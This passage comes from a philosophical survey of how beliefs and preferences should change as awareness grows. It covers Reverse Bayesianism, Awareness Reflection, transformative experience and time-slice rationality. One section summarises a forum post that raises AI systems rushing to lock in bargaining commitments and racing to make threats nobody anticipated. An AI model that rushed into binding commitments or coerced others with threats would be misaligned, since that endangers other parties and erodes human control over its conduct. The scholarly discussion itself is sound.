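Steele and Stefánsson argue that the relative probabilities of old propositions can reasonably change when a discovery is itself evidence about them. Nineteenth-century physicists could ask whether the measured speed of light depends on the observer's motion, but they had never considered special relativity. Once Einstein introduced the theory and they accepted it, they had good reason to become more confident that the measured speed does not depend on the observer's motion.

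Some of these changes are compatible with Karni and Vierø's theorem, because it concerns fully specified states. Suppose that, in the earlier example of the suspected affair, you give an affair a credence of 0.8 and a warm friendship 0.2. After someone mentions a surprise party, you give an affair 0.4, a warm friendship without a party 0.1 and a warm friendship with a party 0.5. An affair used to seem four times as likely as a warm friendship and now seems less likely than one. But given that there is no party, an affair is still four times as likely.

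This change satisfies *Awareness Rigidity*, a principle formulated by Steele and Stefánsson. It requires the new probabilities, given that one of the old possibilities is actual, to equal the old probabilities. Steele and Stefánsson leave open whether a rational person could violate it after an expansion, but argue that she could after a refinement.

In their example, you are deciding whether to see a film that may be a thriller or a comedy. You then realise that its language may be easy or difficult. You think the cinema's owner is simple-minded, so you expect easy language, which you associate with thrillers. Suppose you began with a credence of 0.5 in each genre and now have a credence of 0.8 in easy language. If your credence in a thriller is 0.7 given easy language and 0.3 given difficult language, your overall credence in a thriller rises to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62.

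Awareness Rigidity requires your credence that the film is a thriller to stay at 0.5, because the old possibilities have only been subdivided and still cover every case. You used to be indifferent between a prize if the film is a thriller and the same prize if it is a comedy, but now you prefer the prize on the thriller. You can still rank the prizes as before, so your derived preferences have changed while your fundamental preferences have not.

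A defender of Reverse Bayesianism might reply that you already knew about the owner and so should have expected a thriller. Steele and Stefánsson answer that you had most of the information you needed to infer this but lacked the idea that connected it. A defender could also say that you first think of language difficulty and keep your old ratios, then change them in a separate step. Steele and Stefánsson find the separate step unmotivated. It would also protect the rule from any counterexample, since we could add such a step after every discovery.

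They suggest a restricted rule instead, which says to keep the relative probabilities of two propositions if the discovery is irrelevant as evidence to the comparison between them. If you had realised only that the cinema might be cold, you would have had no reason to change your mind about the genre. This seems right, but to apply the rule you must first judge whether the discovery is relevant. That judgement was the difficult part of the film case, and the rule does not help with it.

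### Experiments with unforeseen prizes

In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2020) tested whether people keep the old ratios. They filled an urn with 24 balls marked with a prize of 80 tokens and 36 marked with a prize of 190, each token worth €0.05. Participants did not know the composition, but they watched 20 draws with replacement. They then estimated the probability of each prize and stated the lowest price at which they would sell a gamble on a draw.

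The experimenters then added the contents of a second urn, previously hidden, to the original one. The new prize was high for some participants and low for others. The experimenters had warned some participants that new prizes might appear, and had told others only that the original urn contained exactly two prizes. Everyone then gave new estimates and prices.

Before the surprise, participants on average assigned zero probability to prizes they had not seen. Afterwards, they did not systematically depart from Reverse Bayesianism. Their selling prices rose after a high new prize and fell after a low one. Participants who had received a warning set higher prices throughout, as if they were hopeful about what they had not yet seen.

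In another experiment, participants drew marbles from an urn without knowing which colours it contained. They again tended to keep the old ratios when a new colour appeared, though they made other well-known errors in updating. About a third still expected an unseen colour after 30 draws.

The result was not guaranteed. In a 2022 version of the paper, Becker and colleagues point out that keeping unequal estimates in proportion takes some mental effort, and that hindsight can distort people's memory of their earlier beliefs. But the 80s and 190s stayed in the urn in the same proportion, 2 to 3, so the surprise was no evidence about their relative frequency. Steele and Stefánsson's restricted rule also requires people to keep the ratio in this kind of case.

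In *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events*, Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2025) confirm the earlier result for new situations that contain parts of the old one. But they find that when a surprise might mean that the old situation no longer exists, people eventually discard their old model for a completely different one. The experiments tested probability estimates and did not directly test whether risk preferences stay the same, because the surprise also changed the gamble that participants were pricing.

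### Arguments that no longer agree

In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, Pettigrew tries to extend six of the arguments for conditionalisation to awareness growth. All six support the same norm for new evidence, but three different norms for new awareness. Some of the arguments allow any new credences, some require the old credences to be an average of the possible new ones, and some require the agent to keep her old credences after a refinement.

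Peter M. Brown's argument from 1976 shows how a requirement can disappear. For new evidence, it goes as follows.

1. An agent knows which pieces of evidence she might receive, and she has a plan that assigns new credences to each.
2. She will later face a decision and choose the option with the highest expected utility by her new credences.
3. Each possible world determines what evidence she will receive, what her plan will then have her believe, and so what she will choose. She can therefore use her present credences to calculate the expected utility of the plan.
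4. Planning to conditionalise always has the highest expected utility, and for any other plan there is some decision in which it does worse.
5. So she should plan to conditionalise and, unless she gets a reason to change the plan, carry it out.

With awareness growth, step 1 looks doubtful because she cannot list the ideas she might have without having them. Pettigrew suggests treating the plan as a disposition, which she can have without knowing about it. But step 3 still fails because the worlds she can now distinguish do not specify which new idea will occur to her. Those worlds therefore do not determine what she will choose, so she cannot calculate the plan's expected utility, and the argument places no restriction on her new credences.

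Another argument has no planning stage. Dmitri Gallow devised it for the accuracy of beliefs, and Pettigrew also gives a practical version. When the agent learns E, she stops caring how her choices would turn out in worlds where E is false. She then uses her old credences in the remaining worlds to compare the choices that different new credences would lead her to make. By this comparison, conditionalising on E always comes out best.

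Now suppose she thinks of a new possibility without learning any evidence. If the discovery is a refinement, she has ruled out no worlds. Judged by her old credences, those credences still lead to the best choices, so she should keep them. If it is an expansion, her old credences do not cover all the worlds she now recognises, so she can no longer use them to calculate an expected utility, and the argument places no restriction on her.

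Pettigrew finds the result for refinement too strict. Suppose you have no information about your friend Jan's politics, so you think she is equally likely to be a liberal, a centrist or a conservative. You then learn that there are two kinds of liberal, ordoliberals and classical liberals. You might reasonably give each of the four positions a credence of ¼, as you would have if you had known about all four from the start. That raises your credence that Jan is a liberal from ⅓ to ½.

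The averaging norm, by contrast, is too weak to help. Suppose you think Jan is equally likely to be on the left or the right. You plan to lower your credence in the left to 5/12 if you come to distinguish socialists from communists, and to raise it to 7/12 if you come to distinguish social from fiscal conservatives. You satisfy the norm because your current credence of ½ is the average of the two planned ones, even though you have no reason for either change.

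Pettigrew concludes that an agent's old credences constrain her only while she still sees the world through them. A discovery often makes her step back from them, typically because she realises she would have formed different credences had she known of the new possibility from the start. Pettigrew does not think any norm determines when she should step back.

A critic could object that this lets people change their credences for no reason and end up worse off whatever happens. Suppose your credence in rain tomorrow is 0.4, and later, without any new evidence, it is 0.8. If we measure error by the squared distance from the truth, your total error is 0.40 if it rains and 0.80 if it does not. Had your credence been 0.6 both times, the totals would have been 0.32 and 0.72. Pettigrew replies that by the later time you can no longer choose to have had 0.6 earlier. Levi made a similar point about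 money pumps.

None of the six arguments supports invariant risk preferences. The practical arguments are about which credences best serve the agent's utilities, and they take those utilities as fixed, apart from ignoring worlds that the evidence has ruled out.

### Reinterpreting the same uncertainty

Some changes of preference that look like discoveries come from noticing how familiar statements are related. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin (2026), in *Failures of Contingent Thinking*, give a test for when an observer can explain a change this way. They study bets that pay a fixed amount if any statement on a list is true. An agent perceives that φ implies ψ if adding φ to a list that already includes ψ never makes the bet more valuable to her. From her preferences over these bets, they construct a set of states and specify which statements she takes to be true in each.

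Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's experiment about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate, illustrates the idea. Most participants thought Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Someone who reads "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist" would pay more for a bet that wins if either statement is true than for a bet on "bank teller" alone. If she then realises that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, she stops paying extra. She now counts "bank teller" as true in a state where she used to count it as false, but she has not ruled out any possibility.

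Piermont and Zuazo-Garin prove that an observer can represent a change in preferences as a reinterpretation of the same states exactly when the agent still perceives every implication she perceived before. She may also perceive new ones. Ordinary learning is a special case, because ruling out states cannot remove an implication.

They apply this distinction to a voting experiment by Ignacio Esponda and Emanuel Vespa. A hidden state is red or blue with equal probability, and a participant votes alongside two computers. She wins $20 if the majority names the right colour. Both computers vote red if the state is red, and each votes blue with probability ⅔ if it is blue. Her vote matters only when the computers disagree, which can happen only if the state is blue, so she should always vote blue. About 80% of participants failed to vote this way even after 40 rounds. A participant who sees the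 computers disagree has new evidence that the state is blue, whereas one who works out that her vote matters only if the state is blue has a new reason to vote blue without any new evidence.

The renter's discovery fails the test. She used to think that if she rented and the rent did not go up, she could stay in the flat. She would therefore have thought that a bet that paid if she could stay gained nothing by also paying if the rent did not go up. Once she realises that the landlord might sell without raising the rent, this second way to win makes the bet more valuable to her. She no longer believes that renting at a steady rent implies she can stay, so an observer cannot explain her new preferences as a reinterpretation of the states she already had.

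A change can pass the test and still be irrational, because the new implications may be mistaken. Someone could come to believe that all bank tellers are feminists and still preserve every implication she perceived before. The test also leaves out changes of taste, since Piermont and Zuazo-Garin measure the payoffs in units of utility. The traveller who reverses her ranking of Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam passes as long as she perceives the same implications on Tuesday as on Monday.

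## Expecting to become aware of more

The conservationist could not have foreseen that she would think of the danger to native plants. But after a few such surprises, she might start to expect more. People often expect to discover something without knowing what it will be. For example, they go to film festivals partly to find genres they have never heard of, and they can still decide whether a ticket is worth the price. Someone who expects a discovery can ask beforehand how her present preferences should relate to the ones she will have afterwards.

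Agents who have often been surprised do not necessarily expect to become aware of more. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) describes agents who abandon their causal beliefs whenever observations contradict them, yet are certain each time that the truth is among the hypotheses they now consider. It contrasts them with an *introspectively unaware* agent, who thinks that her current list may be incomplete. She doesn't know what is missing, because if she did, she could add it to the list and give it some probability.

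### A placeholder for the unknown

Steele and Stefánsson represent this suspicion with a *catch-all*, a placeholder for whatever possibilities the agent suspects she has left out. In their main example, you can go to the beach or stay at home and finish a Netflix series. You have thought of sunny and clouded weather, but you suspect that you have missed some other kind, which is in fact mist. The catch-all, written "??", stands for that other kind. The credences below are theirs, and the utilities are for illustration.

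| | Sunny | Clouded | ?? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Your credence | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Utility of the beach | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Utility of home | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The beach is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 5.8 and home is worth 5, so you prefer the beach. When you later think of mist, you will fill in a possibility you had already allowed for. Formally, every expected discovery is therefore a refinement, even one that feels like an expansion.

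If you were more pessimistic and valued the beach in unknown weather at −4, the beach would be worth only 4 overall. You would stay at home, although you would still prefer the beach supposing the weather is sunny or cloudy. Anyone who knew your other attitudes could infer from these two preferences that you value the beach in unknown weather at less than 1. Steele and Stefánsson think a policy-maker could reasonably have the same pattern of preferences about cooling the planet by injecting reflective particles into the stratosphere. She might reject it because of cases she can't describe, even though she favours it in every case she can, and still maximise expected utility.

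They also argue that evaluating a catch-all is much like ordinary reasoning. When deciding whether to cycle to work, you can give some probability to "an unusual road incident" without listing collisions and swooping magpies. The policy-maker can draw on the history of new technologies, whose unforeseen effects have often been bad. Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, also model people who expect to learn things they cannot now imagine, and derive this expectation from people's choices.

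Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, argues that a catch-all should have neither a definite prior probability nor a definite likelihood (the probability of some piece of evidence if the catch-all is true). It is hard to say, for example, how probable damp sand is if the weather is of a kind you have never thought of. If your credence in the catch-all is indefinite, your credences in sun and cloud can't both be exactly 0.4, because the three must add up to 1. You could still think sun and cloud equally likely. Steele and Stefánsson's principles apply only where the relevant credences are well defined, so Romanovskiy's argument would limit their use without showing them to be false.

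### Awareness Reflection

Suppose you predict that you will gain awareness by some later time and that nothing else will happen to you. *Awareness Reflection* requires your present credence in any proposition you can already consider to equal the credence you expect to have in it then. Steele and Stefánsson also state the principle in a conditional form:

P(A | P⁺) = P⁺(A).

P gives your present credences, and P⁺ gives credences you might have later. On the left, P⁺ stands for the proposition that you will have these later credences once you are more aware.

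This extends van Fraassen's Reflection principle to discoveries, and its appeal is similar. If you expect to be less confident of sun once you have filled in the catch-all, and you think you will be just as rational and well informed then as you are now, you seem to have no reason to wait to lower your confidence. A bookmaker could also exploit a violation with a version of the Dutch book strategy used against the bride. The strategy works even if you don't know what you will discover, as long as you have definite credences about your later credences. Steele and Stefánsson exclude changes caused by mind-altering drugs and other "epistemic interferences", much as Briggs restricted the original principle.

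Awareness Reflection is compatible with large changes of opinion. Suppose you think these two sets of later credences are equally likely and that no others are possible:

| | Sunny | Clouded | ?? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Later, if the discovery favours sun | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Later, if the discovery favours cloud | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Your expected later credence in sun is ½ × 0.6 + ½ × 0.2 = 0.4, which equals your current credence, and the same is true of cloud. You therefore satisfy Awareness Reflection. But you now think sun and cloud equally likely, and you are certain that you will come to think one three times as likely as the other. So you are certain to violate Reverse Bayesianism, which requires the ratio of the two credences to stay the same.

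If you expect to follow Reverse Bayesianism when you fill in the catch-all, you expect all your present credences to stay the same, so you satisfy Awareness Reflection. The Dutch book argument supports only Awareness Reflection, the weaker principle, and Steele and Stefánsson take this as further evidence against Reverse Bayesianism as a general norm.

### From credences to preferences

Their principle for preferences, *Preference Awareness Reflection*, applies when you predict that, between now and some later time, "the only thing that happens is that you gain more awareness". Under this principle, you should not predict that your later ranking of any two actions will differ from your present one.

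The argument for adopting the preferences you expect to have once you are aware of more is that you should defer to someone who is exactly like you except that she is aware of more. If you predict that she would stay at home, you already have a reason to prefer staying at home. Arntzenius used a similar argument about a better-informed friend. The argument doesn't apply to the traveller's reversal, because she doesn't expect to become aware of anything new by Tuesday. Steele and Stefánsson do not claim that people must always match the preferences they expect to have.

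In the technical sense used here, you predict that you will prefer home if the expected value of its later utility for you is higher than the beach's. In the last table, the beach will be worth 7.4 if the discovery favours sun and 4.2 if it favours cloud. Since home is worth 5, there is an even chance that you will come to prefer it. But the average of 7.4 and 4.2 is 5.8, so in the technical sense you predict that you will still prefer the beach.

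You can satisfy the principle while thinking you will probably change your mind. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the beach will come to be worth 4.5 to you and a 20% chance that it will come to be worth 11. The average is again 5.8. If you have to choose now, you should choose the beach, although you think you will probably prefer home later. If "predict" just meant "think likely", the principle would wrongly forbid this.

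A cautious person may find the principle harder to satisfy. Kochov's *A Model of Limited Foresight* (2009) describes an investment whose payments depend on a series of events but always add up to $10. The investor knows that she understands the more distant events poorly, so she values the investment at less than $10. One period later she understands them and values it at exactly $10, however the first event turned out. Kochov allows her to revise her plans in this way when something unforeseen changes how she perceives her situation.

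She need not violate Preference Awareness Reflection, because she may not be able to predict that her valuation will rise. But suppose she has noticed that she always starts by undervaluing investments she does not understand. If she can now predict that she will prefer this one to $9.50 in cash, the principle requires her predicted ranking to match the one she has today. She would have to stop valuing the investment less because she does not understand it, or have some reason to think that it is different from the others.

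### Paying to act on less awareness

Steele and Stefánsson say that a traditional Dutch book argument, like the one for Awareness Reflection, cannot be made against someone who violates the preference principle, presumably because such an argument uses bets priced by a person's credences. If you expect to keep your credences about the weather but to like the beach less, a bookmaker has no difference in prices to exploit.

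A dealer could still exploit you with the version of the swap pump that the traveller could foresee but not avoid. If you plan to spend one day at the beach and one at home, he can charge you to swap the home day for a beach day before the discovery, and then to swap a beach day for a home day after it. So violating the principle can lead to a sure loss through trades, even if not through bets. But the married couple with different tastes could lose money the same way without being irrational.

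Steele and Stefánsson instead base their argument on what you would pay to restrict your own choices. Suppose the beach is worth 5.8 to you and home is worth 5, but you predict that you will stay at home once you know what the catch-all contains. You should then be willing to pay up to 0.8 to remove the option of staying at home. The traveller similarly paid €2 extra for a ticket that nobody could exchange. But your payment seems worse than hers, because you are paying to stop yourself from acting on greater awareness.

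Steele and Stefánsson test this argument against an example in which paying to limit one's options looks reasonable. A father who still remembers the sleepless nights with his toddlers has a vasectomy so that he can't give in to a later temptation to have another child. They suggest that he is better informed now than he will be later, or at least has a more vivid memory of what small children are like. He may also expect to change radically as he gets older. Neither reason applies if you bind yourself to go to the beach.

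This seems the right way to distinguish the two cases, but many real decisions have features of both. Suppose the father also expects to discover advantages of a large family that he cannot yet imagine. His later self will be aware of more but remember less. Preference Awareness Reflection does not apply, because his awareness will not be the only thing that has changed, and he has to judge which change matters more.

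The argument also assumes that it is irrational to pay to act on less information. I. J. Good's 1967 theorem supports a similar claim for ordinary evidence. Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* illustrates the theorem with a race between two horses that you think are equally likely to win. A bet on either horse wins $1 or loses $2, so you would rather not bet. A free weather report would tell you which horse has a ¾ chance of winning, and a bet on that horse has an expected value of ¾ × 1 − ¼ × 2 = $0.25. It is therefore rational to listen to the report before deciding.

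Neth points out that Good's theorem assumes you are certain that you will conditionalise on what you learn. Suppose there is a chance *m* that you will misinterpret the report and back the wrong horse, a bet worth ¼ × 1 − ¾ × 2 = −$1.25. Listening is then worth 0.25 − 1.5*m*. If *m* is more than 1/6, this is negative, and you could rationally refuse the free report or even pay not to hear it.

Steele and Stefánsson can reply that their principle applies only if you expect to be just as rational later. But in Good's case, conditionalisation defines the rational response and connects your later credences to your present ones. They argue that no general rule does this when awareness grows. So you can be sure that you will respond rationally to a discovery without any guarantee that your later choice will look good by your present standards.

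London and Mohseni prove a theorem like Good's for people who stop to think about their options in more detail. Suppose a day at the beach is worth 5.8 to you, and you expect to discover two ways of spending it that are worth 5.8 on average. If they might differ in value and you can choose the better one, you should expect to gain by thinking first, provided that thinking has no drawbacks. But the theorem assumes a reflection principle, London and Mohseni's requirement that present values match expected later values. It shows that someone who satisfies this principle has a reason to welcome discoveries, but it would be circular to use it to argue that everyone should satisfy the principle.

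Partial awareness can also make ordinary information harmful. In *The value of information under unawareness*, Galanis models an agent who has correct probabilities for the events he is aware of but misunderstands what changes in his own awareness reveal. New information can lead him to choose worse than he would have without it. This doesn't refute Preference Awareness Reflection, since a person who expects to make such mistakes should not defer to his later self.

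### When awareness is the only thing that changes

The clause "the only thing that happens is that you gain more awareness" rules out many apparent counterexamples. Hedden objected to other reflection principles because what you will prefer later can depend on what you choose now. Steele and Stefánsson reply that if you make a choice in the meantime, gaining awareness is not the only thing that happens. They also exclude experiences that change your fundamental values so much that, metaphorically, you are no longer the same person.

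It is less clear whether the clause also excludes smaller changes in fundamental preferences. If it excludes them all, then Preference Awareness Reflection follows from Awareness Reflection, since your preferences between fully described outcomes will stay the same and you expect no overall change in your credences. The principle would then have no implications for whether fundamental preferences should stay fixed. Steele and Stefánsson want the principle to bear on when preferences between fully described outcomes should survive a discovery, so they argue for it directly, without assuming that those preferences will survive.

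We can test the principle on the person who preferred instant coffee to tea until she tried fresh coffee. Suppose she has not tried it yet and cannot imagine the taste, but her friends have told her that afterwards she will find instant coffee unpleasant and prefer tea. If we count this as only a gain in awareness, the principle requires her to prefer tea today, which can't be right while she still enjoys instant coffee. If we say that her taste will also change, the principle does not apply, but then we have excluded the case because of the change we wanted to assess.

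Perhaps we could separate tasting the coffee from becoming aware of its taste. But this is difficult when, as in her case, a person can become aware of something only by experiencing it.

### Transformative experience

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that many major decisions involve experiences of this kind. A blind person who gains sight learns what seeing is like, which no testimony could have taught her. Becoming a parent may be similar. Paul calls an experience *epistemically transformative* if a person can learn what it is like only by having it, and *personally transformative* if it changes what she fundamentally values. Paul concludes that people cannot choose rationally in the usual way when the value of an option depends on an experience they can't yet assess.

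Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, accept that transformative experiences are radical but deny that they make rational choice impossible. They treat these experiences as awareness growth. For example, a new parent may discover a kind of tiredness in which she can still function, or realise that her child's sociability affects how much she enjoys other people's company. Before having the child, she doesn't know what the possible experiences are or which one she will have. A catch-all can represent the experiences she can't describe.

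Paul would ask how the prospective parent could decide what value to give the catch-all. Steele and Stefánsson suggest that she consider how someone who had undergone the change, but otherwise shared her beliefs and preferences, would judge the outcome. To do this, she can observe parents who resemble her and draw on her own past surprises. Steele and Stefánsson think this evidence is a better basis than her general attitude to surprise. They interpret Karni and Vierø, and Paul, as proposing that she rely on that attitude. Experience may also support different expectations for different decisions. Someone changing careers might expect surprises that are sometimes moderately good and sometimes moderately bad.

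They state this as a further reflection principle. Let f(E) be the outcome of option f if E is true, and let v and v⁺ be her present and later value functions. Then

v(f(E) | v⁺) = v⁺(f(E)).

Supposing that she will value the outcome at some amount after an enlightening gain in awareness, she should value it at that amount now. Under special conditions, including that she is sure she will gain awareness and keep her credences about the events in the table, they conclude that its present value is the average of its possible later values:

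v(f(E)) = Σᵢ P(vᵢ⁺) · vᵢ⁺(f(E)).

The average also requires that the choice not affect the probabilities of the later values, a condition parenthood may not meet. Suppose a woman thinks that if she has a child, there is a 0.8 chance that she will come to value some outcome of parenthood at 10 and a 0.2 chance that she will value it at −5. The outcome's expected value if she has a child is therefore 7. If she doesn't have one, the chances are reversed and the expected value is −2. If she thinks she is equally likely to have a child or not, each later value has an overall probability of ½, and the formula gives 2.5. The less likely she thinks she is to become a parent, the lower the value the formula gives to parenthood.

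Steele and Stefánsson start from Jeffrey's averaging formula, which gives 7 here. Replacing its conditional probabilities with overall ones causes the same problem as it did with Mary's lottery ticket, because what she is likely to value depends on her choice. The conditional version of their principle doesn't have this problem.

The 2022 paper also says more about changes in fundamental values than the book does. A woman who expects parenthood to change her values may think it will make her more enlightened, or may think it will turn her into someone she has no reason to defer to. Steele and Stefánsson say that in either case she can defer to just those possible later selves who are more enlightened. They think she must have at least a little confidence that an enlightening change is possible.

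This extends the principle to some changes of value, but she must first decide which changes would be enlightening. Suppose two women both predict that they will come to care more about their children than about their work. One thinks she will have discovered what matters, while the other thinks exhaustion and affection will have distorted her judgement. They can evaluate parenthood differently without either violating the principle, because it does not settle whether the change would be an improvement.

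### Expected and unexpected discoveries

Like the reflection principles for desires, these principles are synchronic norms, because they relate your present attitudes to your present predictions. Steele and Stefánsson say this about their principle for belief, and Elmitt (2023), in a review of *Beyond Uncertainty*, reads both of the book's reflection principles as constraints on attitudes at one time. If you prefer the beach but predict that greater awareness will make you prefer home, you can restore consistency by changing your preference or by finding a reason to change your prediction.

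When the conservationist preferred to release the moth, she predicted no change in her ranking, so she satisfied Preference Awareness Reflection. She did not violate it when she thought of the native plants and changed her mind, and she would not have violated it by keeping her old ranking or by deciding for no reason that she now liked pests. After the discovery, the principle constrains only her new predictions.

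### Commitments made too early

A person who has committed to a plan needs a way to respond to a discovery she did not predict. The forum post *Open-minded updatelessness* proposes one for *updateless* agents, who keep following the plan that looked best before they received any information. It addresses the possibility that AI systems might hurry to commit before they have thought of everything relevant, because committing first can be an advantage in bargaining.

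It uses a version of the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. The other driver moves first and can perfectly predict how Alice will respond. For illustration, suppose Alice gets 1 if only he swerves, −1 if only she swerves and −10 if they crash. If she commits to daring no matter what he does, he will predict this and swerve. She makes the commitment but then sees him dare, and it occurs to her for the first time that he might be a "crazy" driver who dares no matter what.

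A *closed-minded* agent ignores the discovery and keeps her commitment. An *open-minded* agent works out the probability she should have given to a crazy driver at the outset, had she thought of one, and follows the plan that would have been best then. If that probability is *p*, always daring was worth (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × (−10) = 1 − 11*p*. Planning to swerve if he dares was worth −1, because a normal driver would predict it and dare. Alice should therefore swerve if *p* is more than 2/11, or about 18%. If *p* is only 10%, she keeps her commitment and crashes, even though she has just seen him dare.

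Open-mindedness can leave an agent worse off. A normal driver who knows that Alice would swerve once she thought of crazy drivers can make her think of them by daring. She then gets −1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have got 1 from the same driver. Under *open-minded updatelessness*, Alice accepts this lower payoff because she would have chosen the same plan if she had been aware of crazy drivers from the start. In the comments, one reader objects that agents could still race to influence one another by making threats that nobody had thought of.

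Another commenter objects, in effect, that Alice should have allowed for unknown kinds of driver in her original probabilities. The reply is that such a catch-all might have made her more careful about committing herself, but she would still have to decide what to do once she knew what it contained. Steele and Stefánsson's principles could help her before the discovery, while open-mindedness is meant to guide her after it. It replaces the probabilities she had with the ones she now thinks she should have had, so it doesn't require her new attitudes to stay close to her old ones.

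The post leaves open whether agents should also be open-minded about their values, and refers to the problem of ontological crises. The answer makes no difference for the conservationist, because her values stay the same. She can ask what she would have planned if she had thought of the native plants, and send back the moths. But if the traveller may ask what she would have planned on Monday with Tuesday's tastes, she can give up any commitment to go to Cardiff as soon as she stops wanting to go. If agents may not judge earlier commitments by their new values, a believer who promised to obey God and now finds the idea of God meaningless has to judge her promise by values she can no longer state.

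## Whether rationality governs change as well as states

None of the arguments so far has produced a norm that the traveller breaks by reversing her ranking without warning. Some philosophers think no such norm exists. On their view, what a person ought to believe or prefer depends only on her state of mind at the time, so her past attitudes matter only through what they have left behind, such as memories.

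### Time-slice rationality

In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden defends this view, named after the idea of a time-slice, a person as she is at one moment. It combines two claims. According to *Synchronicity*, your past and future attitudes have no direct bearing on which attitudes you ought to have now. According to *Impartiality*, your beliefs about your own past and future attitudes should play the same role in your thinking as your beliefs about other people's attitudes. Sarah Moss defends a similar position.

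Hedden imagines a physicist who favours a different interpretation of quantum mechanics at breakfast, mid-morning, lunch and tea, without learning anything new. Physicists at a conference in Frankfurt hold the same range of views, and nobody thinks they are irrational to disagree. Hedden thinks the two cases differ because of the evidence involved, not because one person has to agree with himself over time in a way that different people need not agree with one another. The people at the conference have different evidence, while the first physicist has the same evidence all day, and Hedden holds that it supports only one opinion. On this view, the physicist spends most of the day holding opinions his evidence doesn't support, but changing his mind is not an additional mistake.

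In one of Hedden's arguments, a machine in New York scans a woman, destroys her body and creates exact copies of her in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether she survives as one copy, both or neither. Hedden argues that we can work out what the Los Angeles copy ought to believe from that copy's evidence alone. If rationality required conditionalisation, we would first have to settle whether the copy is the original woman, because conditionalisation ties their credences together only if they are the same person.

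Hedden's paper is about belief, but its argument also applies to preferences. Suppose the original woman preferred Cardiff to Amsterdam and the copy prefers Amsterdam. If rationality requires people to keep their fundamental preferences, we cannot tell whether the copy is irrational until we know whether she is the same person as the original.

Hedden also argues that being rational means responding sensibly to your own perspective, which consists of your present state of mind. In an example from Arntzenius, a coin toss decides whether you travel to Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. If you go by the sea, your memory of the journey will be replaced on arrival by a false memory of mountains. Suppose you go by the mountains. On the way you should be certain of your route, but once you arrive your credence should drop to ½, since you would remember mountains either way. If you conditionalised,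 you would stay certain, because you have learned nothing new about your route.

Similarly, if the traveller wakes on Tuesday with no memory of Monday's ranking, she cannot consult it. A critic could reply that forgetting only excuses her for breaking the norm. But most of us remember what we wanted yesterday, and on Hedden's view that memory can count as evidence. If the traveller spent Monday evening comparing the two cities, she can learn something about them from her old preference, as she could from a friend's careful comparison.

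DiGiovanni's blog post *Against dynamic consistency* uses Hedden's view to deny that rationality requires dynamic consistency. Hedden treats a Dutch book strategy as a prisoner's dilemma between a person's earlier and later selves, much as Rabinowicz compared the victim of a money pump to a couple who disagree.

Hedden's version of time-slice rationality is strict about changes of taste, although the general view sounds permissive. *Reasons without Humans* (Lenman 2017), a review of Hedden's later book, reports that he rejects a norm against changing one's preferences between fully specified possible worlds. He replaces it with *preference uniqueness*, which says that only one set of such preferences is rational given a body of evidence. If the traveller has the same evidence on both days, her opposite rankings of the cities cannot both be rational. But if Monday's ranking was wrong, she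 ought to have changed it.

Hedden argues that ideally rational people would be certain which worlds are better, because the basic truths about value can be known without experience. Lenman doubts that any interesting truths of this kind are independent of human nature and society. He also points out that nobody has preferences between fully specified worlds, because they are too large to think about. The conservationist had not even thought of native plants, so a norm about how she ranks complete worlds is little help to her.

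Without preference uniqueness, a time-slice theorist has no grounds for objecting to the traveller's reversal. Each of the traveller's rankings meets the synchronic norms, and the theorist recognises no other norms.

### Norms on reasoning

Podgorski (2016), in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, argues that there could be diachronic norms even if Hedden's claim about what we ought to believe at each moment is true. He compares Hedden's reasoning to Zeno's paradox of the arrow. Zeno concluded that an arrow never moves because it does not change its position at any single instant, overlooking that moving takes time. Likewise, someone ordered by a police officer not to move can disobey only over an interval, not at a single instant. Podgorski thinks that some failures of rationality also occur only over an interval.

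Podgorski's norms apply to processes such as reasoning, which involve causes as well as a sequence of attitudes. A series of lightning strikes could rearrange someone's credences exactly as conditionalisation requires, but she would not have reasoned well. This also gives him an answer to the puzzle about the copies, because we can ask whether the original woman's thoughts caused the copy's thoughts in the right way without deciding whether they are the same person.

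In one of Podgorski's examples, Minnie enjoys breaking promises, but she is superstitious and always keeps those she makes on the thirteenth of the month. On the thirteenth, she promises to come to your party. You start to form the belief that she will come, but you forget the date at the exact moment you finish. Your remaining evidence suggests that she won't come. Podgorski thinks your new belief is still rational, because you formed it by responding well to the evidence you had while you were reasoning.

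A time-slice theorist could accept norms on reasoning but derive them from norms on states, by saying that good reasoning is whatever tends to produce the attitudes one ought to have. Lenman's example of Professor Lucky makes this less attractive. She forms all her beliefs and decisions at random and, by coincidence, always gets them right. She is surely not rational, but if reasoning matters only as a means to the right attitudes, it is hard to say what she lacks.

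Podgorski makes a good case that some norms apply to reasoning over time, but these norms would not determine how ≽₂ must relate to ≽₁. Strohmaier and Messerli suggest that someone who no longer cares about philosophy as an intellectual endeavour might come to prefer a career in carpentry, but probably not one in mathematical logic. She has reasoned badly if she moves to logic on those grounds, but she may have reasoned well if she moves because she has discovered that logicians are better paid. Her rankings before and after could be the same in both cases, so the rankings alone don't show whether she violated a norm on reasoning.

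The traveller did no reasoning, since she just woke up with different tastes. To criticise her, we would need a further norm that fundamental preferences may change *only* through reasoning. Podgorski doesn't argue for such a norm, and if we accepted it, we would also have to criticise the person who stopped liking instant coffee after tasting fresh.

### Why a change of mind can look foolish

Sudden changes of mind often seem irrational, which is puzzling if there are no diachronic norms. *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* (Doody 2019) offers an explanation based on two game shows.

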